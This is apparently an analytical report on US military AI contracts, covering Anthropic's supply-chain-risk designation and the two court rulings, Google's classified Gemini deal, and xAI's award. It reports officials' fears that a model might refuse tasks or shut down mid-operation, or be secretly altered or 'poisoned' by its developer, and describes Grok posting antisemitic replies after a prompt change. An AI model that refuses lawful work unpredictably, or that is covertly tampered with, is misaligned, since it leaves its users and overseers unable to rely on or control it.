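On surveillance, Amodei noted that the law lets agencies buy Americans' personal records without a warrant. He argued that a shortage of analysts to read and connect those records used to limit what agencies could do with them, and that AI removes that limit. Legality was therefore no longer an adequate test, because conduct that Congress and the courts never had reason to forbid could now expose most of the population. Anthropic also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

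Better models would weaken Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons but strengthen its case for limiting surveillance until Congress changed the law.

Michael called both issues "red herrings". He told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance was not the department's business, since it was neither the FBI nor Homeland Security, and that it did not want to invade anyone's privacy. He also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, because AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet. That charge has some merit, but an AI company cannot put anyone under investigation. His claim that domestic surveillance was not the department's business is weaker, because the department includes the National Security Agency. If the department did not want to analyse Americans' data in bulk, it would have given up little by promising Anthropic not to.

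It is unclear how much Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would have protected anyone, because it covered only one company's model and the department could run the same data through another. Anthropic also could not see what military users did with Claude. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The limit would have kept Anthropic from authorising mass surveillance and given it grounds to complain if it learned of any. Protecting Americans in general would take legislation, and Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare that Congress should set these terms instead of a defense secretary and a chief executive.

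### What each side says it offered

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic proposed on missile defense. Michael swore in a court declaration that at the December meeting Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for an exception. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defense and similar uses. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. Both accounts could be partly true if someone made a clumsy remark in the meeting that the drafts did not reflect. The drafts matter more because they would have bound both sides. The Northern District of California also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

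Anthropic also gave up most of its old restrictions. Late in the talks, according to thezvi, it offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, provided that Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Some of thezvi's information came from private sources.

On weapons, the Pentagon offered to affirm that it would keep appropriate human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this phrase let the department decide that no override was appropriate. thezvi reports that the department was willing at the last minute to drop most uses of the phrase, and he thinks the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons.

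The remaining dispute was over data. According to thezvi, the department insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Amodei described the same sticking point in an internal memo. According to Coinlive's summary of the memo, the department proposed near the end of the talks to remove a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data", which Anthropic considered its core protection against mass surveillance. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side or from someone sympathetic to it, but they fit the Pentagon's public position, which never included a promise not to collect or analyse such data.

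Each side had reasons to doubt the other's good faith. Michael believed Anthropic was leaking to the press to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who disliked Trump. Michael himself had held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, according to financial disclosures that The Next Web mentions.

Even so, many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought they had nearly reached a deal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 4 March, five days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, OpenAI had published an amendment to its own agreement that restricted the use of commercially acquired data about Americans.

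## Anthropic's exclusion and the two court rulings

The government responded to Anthropic's refusal with several measures, and two federal courts later disagreed about whether they were lawful. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that most of them were illegal retaliation. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the one that matters most to the military, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. That ruling also affects other suppliers because it lets the Pentagon treat a limit a company states openly in its contract as a security risk.

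### From a social media post to a removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase the technology out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

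About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lin's court, the Northern District of California, reproduced both posts in its August judgment and described how quickly agencies obeyed. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model.

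Afterwards, on 2 March, Emil Michael finished a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He described the model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for a say in operations, fought the department in the press and questioned one use of Claude. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day.

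The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of its systems as soon as practical and within 180 days. The order also required officials to write the ban into contractors' current and future contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, dates the order to 6 March, making the deadline 2 September. Lin dates the order to 5 March.

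### Ending a contract, barring a product, shunning a company

In its announcements, the government conflated three acts with very different effects. Suppose a company uses Claude in an intelligence platform it builds for the Army, and its accountants separately use Claude for payroll. If the Pentagon ends its own agreement with Anthropic, neither use has to change. If it bars Claude from military systems, the company must remove Claude from the platform, but the accountants can keep using it. If it forbids contractors to deal with Anthropic at all, the accountants must stop using Claude too.

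Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is less clear whether the Pentagon formally ended its agreements with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry on the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation. But government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and argued that it had therefore suffered little harm.

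Hegseth relied on two statutes to bar Anthropic's products from other companies' military work, because a decision not to buy the products would not have done that. He had no statute for the ban on all dealings with Anthropic, which Lin called a "secondary boycott". The government's lawyers conceded this and asked her to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote, but they would not agree to an order blocking the ban. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

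### Two statutes, and so two courts

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, plant a malicious function in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

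The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition also mentions sabotage and malicious functions, but its list of verbs ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert". The older law covers only Defense Department contracts, while the 2018 Act could cover all federal contracts, according to Lawfare. Hegseth used the 2018 Act only for his own department. The government had hardly ever used such powers before. *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, counts one earlier order under the 2018 Act, issued in September 2025 against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

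Challenges under the two statutes also begin in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear that challenge. A challenge under the older law begins in an ordinary trial court, where Anthropic could also challenge the two social media posts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, knowing that a win in one would leave the other designation in place.

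On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warned contractors that the section 4713 exclusion was still in effect.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during an armed conflict than to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

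### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

In her judgment of 27 August, Lin made most of her March findings final. She ruled without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. Under the First Amendment, the government may not punish a company for speaking on public issues. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures regardless of the speech.

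The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed. The two limits had been in place for years while the department granted Anthropic security clearances and praised Claude, and she found no record of officials calling the company untrustworthy before the dispute became public. Officials also gave Anthropic's speech as a reason in their own documents. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become an unacceptable threat partly because of Anthropic's conduct in the press.

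The government's best evidence on motive was probably Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, which threatened Anthropic with designation unless it accepted the contract terms. The ultimatum suggests that Anthropic could have avoided designation by accepting in time, whatever its chief executive had said in public. Lin answered that accepting would not have helped, because the government's lawyers now feared secret tampering regardless of what the contract allowed. That answer is not entirely convincing, because a legal argument made months later is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. But the government had to prove that Anthropic's speech made no difference, and Michael's memorandum made that very hard to prove.

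Lin held that Congress had aimed the older statute at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is quite different, and she wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn. The department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth did not discuss any less intrusive measure in his six letters to congressional committees.

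Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and let the company respond before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the memorandum's mistaken assumption that it could reach installed models, which could have changed the outcome. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before handing it over.

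The Pentagon tests every new version before use, which should reduce that risk. At a hearing on 30 July, the Justice Department replied that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like physical hardware, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. This description is fair, but it applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other such models, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

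The government's later conduct also weakened that claim. Starting in April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for cyber defense. Lin cited news reports that the department's National Security Agency had begun to use it. Officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to install a new model from the company they suspected. They might do so if they were worried only about the limits on Claude's use, since cyber defense involves neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance of Americans.

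Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also rejected one of its claims against several agencies that had taken only interim steps. She ruled for Anthropic on the rest, threw out the section 3252 designation and both parts of Hegseth's post, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the president's order.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" and "deny"

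On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed the kind of risk the 2018 Act covers. It also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

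Anthropic had argued that the Act was meant for hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier had to have some ill intent to count as a risk. The majority disagreed, saying the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It relied on dictionary meanings that CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes. "Manipulate" can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" can mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those meanings, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that a supplier will control how its product works so as not to allow some use of it.

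Anthropic's limits easily fit that definition. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The worry makes sense because a model trained to refuse certain tasks could do so at a bad moment without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

It makes less sense for the two limits in dispute. They existed only in the contract, so breaking them would not have shut Claude down. Anthropic might train future models more strictly, but the Pentagon decides whether to install them.

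Henderson thought the majority had misread the Act and that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". At the hearing in May, she had told the lawyers that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The text partly supports both sides. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one verb, which suggests that the others can apply without malice. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and readers normally take a general word in that position to cover the same kind of act as the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's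 reading seems more natural, mainly because the majority's reading turns so many ordinary licence terms into potential security risks.

The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be right. "Subvert" sounds more hostile than "manipulate", and the older law explicitly requires the risk to come from an adversary. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the First Amendment, because both courts judged the same officials' reaction to the same public dispute. But Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the boycott, which went far beyond protecting military systems, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion.

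### What is still in force

| Measure | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | Lin has barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lin struck it down, and the government concedes that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | In force, because the D.C. Circuit upheld it |
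| Ending contracts or choosing another supplier | Lawful throughout, if the Pentagon follows the usual rules |

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot forbid a contractor to use Claude elsewhere in its business. Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic again. In the earlier example, the company has to remove Claude from the Army's platform, but its accountants can keep using it.

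Some contractors may find the line harder to follow. In July the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that military customers were using different wording when they asked contractors to certify their position on Anthropic. Several large contractors had also written their own forms, so a subcontractor might have to sign something the government had never asked for. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Hegseth had no legal power to order the boycott, but it will partly take effect if many contractors stop using those products.

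Both rulings could still change. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

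By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the full court is willing to overturn such rulings, but judging how likely it is to take this case also requires knowing how many similar requests it turned down.

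### Whether any supplier's limits could count as a risk

Under the majority's reading, a contractual limit can be a security risk even if the supplier states it openly and means no harm. The defense secretary must still find that the limit endangers the department's systems, but judges will defer heavily to that finding. Henderson warned that a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable now presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

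A company might license mapping software to the Army for 500 users and program it to lock out the 501st. It would control how the product operates and refuse to allow a use. A secretary is unlikely to call this a threat to national security, but under the majority's definition the company would have to rely on his good sense and on judges who are reluctant to second-guess him.

CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies that had supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling has turned a protection against foreign spying into a possible means of coercing suppliers. As early as April, an industry source said companies feared losing work over their past decisions or public positions, however well they performed, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. When Lin ruled in August, the head of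 another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, welcomed the end of this uncertainty, but it returned within a month.

The government answers that the military needs to know its tools will work for any lawful task. After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outsider to file a brief on the government's side at the D.C. Circuit, made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but to justify the label as well, the government needs to explain why ending its contracts with Anthropic would not have been enough.

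The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could still have reached military systems as another company's subcontractor. This was a serious argument because Claude had entered classified networks through Palantir. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has formally excluded. The rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so it might not have kept out the ordinary version of Claude. The Pentagon could still have told Palantir and others, contract by contract, not to supply Claude, which would have been slower but would not have required calling an American company a security risk.

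The ruling also matters for OpenAI, whose 2026 agreement contains written limits on surveillance and weapons. The company says it also runs its own filters on the system. Blocking a request with a filter is a clearer case of controlling a product to deny a use than anything Anthropic could do to Claude Gov. OpenAI's protection is that the Pentagon agreed to those terms. But the Pentagon also signed with Anthropic in July 2025, while both of Anthropic's limits were in force, and declared the company a risk less than eight months later.

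## Google: from leaving Project Maven to Gemini on military networks

Google gave up its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon in 2018 because its employees objected, and the department hired another company. Google later dropped its public ban on AI for weapons and supplied the first chatbot on the Pentagon's staff portal. In April 2026, two months after Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Its employees again protested, this time in a letter, and Google signed the agreement on the day the letter became public.

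### Leaving Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google took the work through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and The Intercept (2018) reported that it did so to conceal its role. After the contract became public in March 2018, executives played it down as a $9 million deal, although Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

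More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel its Project Maven contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google still finished the work and did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts.

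Six days later Google published its AI Principles. Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

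The company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) told customers that Google would complete its Maven contract in line with the principles, so she evidently did not think they plainly ruled out analysing drone footage. She also conceded that Google could not control everything customers did with its technology.

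In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it was unsure the work would fit its AI principles. Fortune (2018) reported that Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single winner, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

Palantir took over the Maven contract after Google left. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes how the programme grew into the Maven Smart System, which commanders have used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the military. The protest kept Google out of targeting for a while but did not stop the military from using AI for it.

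### Removing the exclusions

On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of things it would not build. It organised the new principles around three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

Google's *Responsible AI* gave several reasons. AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had published their own safety frameworks. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. Google believed that democracies should win it, and that companies sharing their values should help governments build AI that "supports national security".

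The first reason is partly convincing, because a model that summarises reports for a hospital can do the same for officers choosing targets, so a rule about a technology's main purpose is hard to apply to it. But that supports restricting uses instead of technologies. None of the reasons explains why Google had to stop ruling out surveillance that violates international norms, which democracies presumably don't need to win.

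Google still promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks. It also said it would consider whether a customer wanted "bespoke research and development" or widely available technology. The 2018 principles had included a similar test, but it mattered much more after Google removed the exclusions.

Human rights groups objected within two days. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance and for software that generates targets. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) questioned how closely Google had followed the old principles, but pointed out that employees had at least been able to cite them when objecting to a project. The biggest practical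 loss is probably that engineers can no longer point to a published prohibition and have to persuade managers that a project's risks outweigh its benefits.

### The 2025 agreement and the cloud business

Google signed its prototype agreement with CDAO five months later. Kelly announced that it covered cloud computing as well as AI. *Google Wins $200m Contract with US DoD* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that the department would get access to Google's tensor processing units, which are its AI chips, and to its data centres across the continental United States.

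Google owns the chips, the data centres and the model. A company that sells only models has to run them on another company's computers, as Anthropic did with Amazon's and OpenAI with Microsoft's. When Google offered Gemini for Government to civilian agencies for $0.47 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called owning all three a "full stack approach" (GSA, 2025).

Google could also sell computing to the military without going through CDAO. Since December 2022 it had held a place on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract that covers cloud services at every level of classification. AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract* gives a ceiling of $9 billion and notes that the Pentagon obligated nothing at the start because it pays through individual orders. HigherGov lists one such order from September 2025, worth up to $3.7 million over a year, for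 Google cloud services that include a Secret-level platform. The order's maximum value is nearly twice what CDAO obligated when Google signed its frontier agreement.

If a prototype leads an office to use more AI, Google can earn money from the computing as well as the model. The prototype itself hardly matters to Google's finances. Google's cloud division reported a $240 billion backlog of undelivered orders in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and the full $200 million would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of that.

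A supply-chain risk designation like Anthropic's could have cost Google far more, because military contractors might have had to remove its cloud services as well as Gemini from their Pentagon work. Google therefore had more reason than Anthropic to avoid a dispute. It probably also had more bargaining power, because the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace than a company that supplied only a model.

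### GenAI.mil

Google's most visible military work began on 9 December 2025, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its chatbot portal for staff, with Gemini as the only model. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Hegseth emailed the workforce about it and called the launch "a giant step toward mass AI adoption". In a memorandum the same day, he suggested using it to write documents and do research, according to Arroyo (2025) in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. Google Cloud gave more routine examples, such as summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails.

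The portal is cleared to impact level 5, which excludes classified material. Gemini can check its answers against Google Search, which the Department of Defense said "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers. That should help with public facts but will help less with the department's internal business, which is mostly not on the web. A model can also misread a page it finds.

The often-quoted figure of 3 million is the number of people with access, whether or not they log in. Google Cloud (2025) applied it to civilian and military personnel in its launch announcement, and Vincent also includes contractors.

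Graham's figure of more than 2 million users in one week is a better guide to use. It would mean that about two-thirds of the people with access used the portal that week, an unusually high share for office software less than a year old. But somebody who asked one question counts the same as somebody who worked in the portal all day. Hegseth had also told people to use it, so the count is weak evidence that they found it useful.

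Gemini was the only chatbot on the portal for almost nine months, and Google added Gemini agents in March 2026. The Pentagon had said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, but the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on 31 August. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. By the end of August, staff had spent most of a year learning to work with Gemini, which gives Google a head start even if all three chatbots are equally good.

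### The classified agreement of April 2026

In mid-April, Google was negotiating over classified work and seeking contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and against fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports. These limits were much like Anthropic's. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google and the Pentagon signed a deal on 27 April.

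The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms, which allow the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes a sentence from the agreement under which Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including software for selecting targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not" carries no legal weight. In his view, ignoring the sentence would be unwelcome but would not break the contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between identifying a target and firing. The phrase can also apply to surveillance, in which case the wording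 would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervised it.

Google also has no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. For example, an intelligence office might buy location records and ask Gemini to list everyone who attended a protest, only for a filter to block the request. If the search is lawful, the office can ask Google to loosen the filter, and on Bullock's reading Google must do so. OpenAI would be in a stronger position to refuse, because its March amendment restricts the use of bought data and the company says it has full discretion over its filters.

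Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, both judged Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's, based on the parts of each agreement that had become public (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Bullock cautioned that other sections of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances.

Some of the reported terms are better supported than others, partly because the agreement is not public. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a second source for one of the terms.

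| Reported term | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon gets access to Gemini for classified work | A Pentagon official and a Google spokesperson, to Bloomberg |
| It may use Gemini for any lawful purpose | The Information's source, and another who spoke to Axios |
| Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without oversight | The Information's quotation; Google publicly affirmed the general position |
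| Google has no veto over lawful operations | The Information's quotation, and a public post by a Google DeepMind scientist |
| Google adjusts its filters at the government's request | The Information, and the same post |

The scientist, Alex Turner, may have relied on The Information's report, so his post may not be independent evidence. It is also unclear which contract the two sides amended. A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of a November agreement, but the CDAO agreement dates from July.

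Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice. The Next Web reported that Google told the government it lacked resources, but that records reviewed by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal fits Google's 2025 principles, which distinguish building a custom tool from selling a general one.

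That distinction keeps Google's engineers from designing drone swarms but does much less to limit what the military can do with Gemini. Google is supplying the model through an API, which lets a customer's own programs send it requests, so a contractor could write a program that uses Gemini to turn spoken orders into instructions for drones. On a classified network, Google probably wouldn't know about the program, and if it did, it would have little basis for objecting beyond the words "should not".

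### The protest and why it failed

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so nobody at Google can see what users ask or do with the answers. The employees' letter to Pichai raised this problem and concluded that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only if it agreed to "reject any classified workloads". AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. About a third withheld their names, citing fear of retaliation. The total had reached about 1,000 a week later, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

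Google's managers did not give way, and told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military. *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* cites a Financial Times report that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that working with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that Google publicly described itself as part of "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. That description was fair, since OpenAI and xAI had already signed and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms by early May. But Walker argued for working with governments in general and did not address the complaint that Google could not see what its models were doing.

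Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks its staff have lost much of their power since 2018. Layoffs have made workers easier to ignore. Google has also closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which makes organising harder. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard about the deal, because Google never clearly announced it to them.

These explanations are plausible, but Google's position had also changed, and a petition four times as large might still have failed. In 2018 employees asked Google to give up a small contract in a new line of business, and it lost little by leaving except the prospect of growth. By 2026 it had been selling cloud services to the military under a major contract for more than three years, and Gemini was on the Pentagon's staff portal. Anthropic had also just shown what could happen to a company that refused.

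In May, employees at Google DeepMind in Britain began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI developer (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google declined to recognise their unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, 2026, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). A spokesperson said the request was for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday. Recognition on those terms would give employees more protection when they speak up, but no formal say over which customers get Gemini.

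## xAI: Grok for Government and the question of safety testing before award

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its chatbot, Grok, answers users publicly on Musk's social network, X, so its mistakes have a large audience. In July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon signed a contract with xAI on the same terms as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were more established developers. If a poor safety record could keep a company out of the programme, it should have kept xAI out.

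### From the Hitler posts to the award

In early July Musk promoted an update he said would significantly improve Grok. By 8 July the chatbot was posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the extremist posts continued for 16 hours.

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. It said the update contained "deprecated code" that had made Grok susceptible to the posts of X users, including extremists, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The fault was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. xAI said the underlying model was not to blame, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

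Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought it was less of an accident. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said Grok's team had changed the prompt to nudge the chatbot towards a particular view.

xAI's explanation might partly reassure a military buyer, since a military Grok could run with a different prompt and without X posts to imitate. But xAI had also changed a live product's behaviour with a few lines of text and failed to catch the result beforehand. An intelligence office that used Grok for daily summaries would want to know who could edit the prompt and what tests an edit had to pass.

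The Pentagon announced the award on Monday 14 July, and xAI launched Grok for Government the same day. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* describes Grok for Government as a suite of products for federal, state, local and national security customers. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that xAI also promised custom models for classified settings and engineers with security clearances.

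Officials had almost certainly chosen xAI before 8 July, because six days is very little time to negotiate such an agreement, but they could still have delayed it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the contract "wrong" and "dangerous". The department replied in NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition* that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs". It said the risks "did not warrant excluding" the technology and that it would manage them during the prototype work.

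### How xAI joined the programme

Glenn Parham, a technical lead for generative AI at CDAO, worked on the planned agreements from October 2024 until he took a government buyout in March 2025. He told NBC News that up to then there had been no discussions with xAI. The plan had focused on more established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI's inclusion "kind of came out of nowhere".

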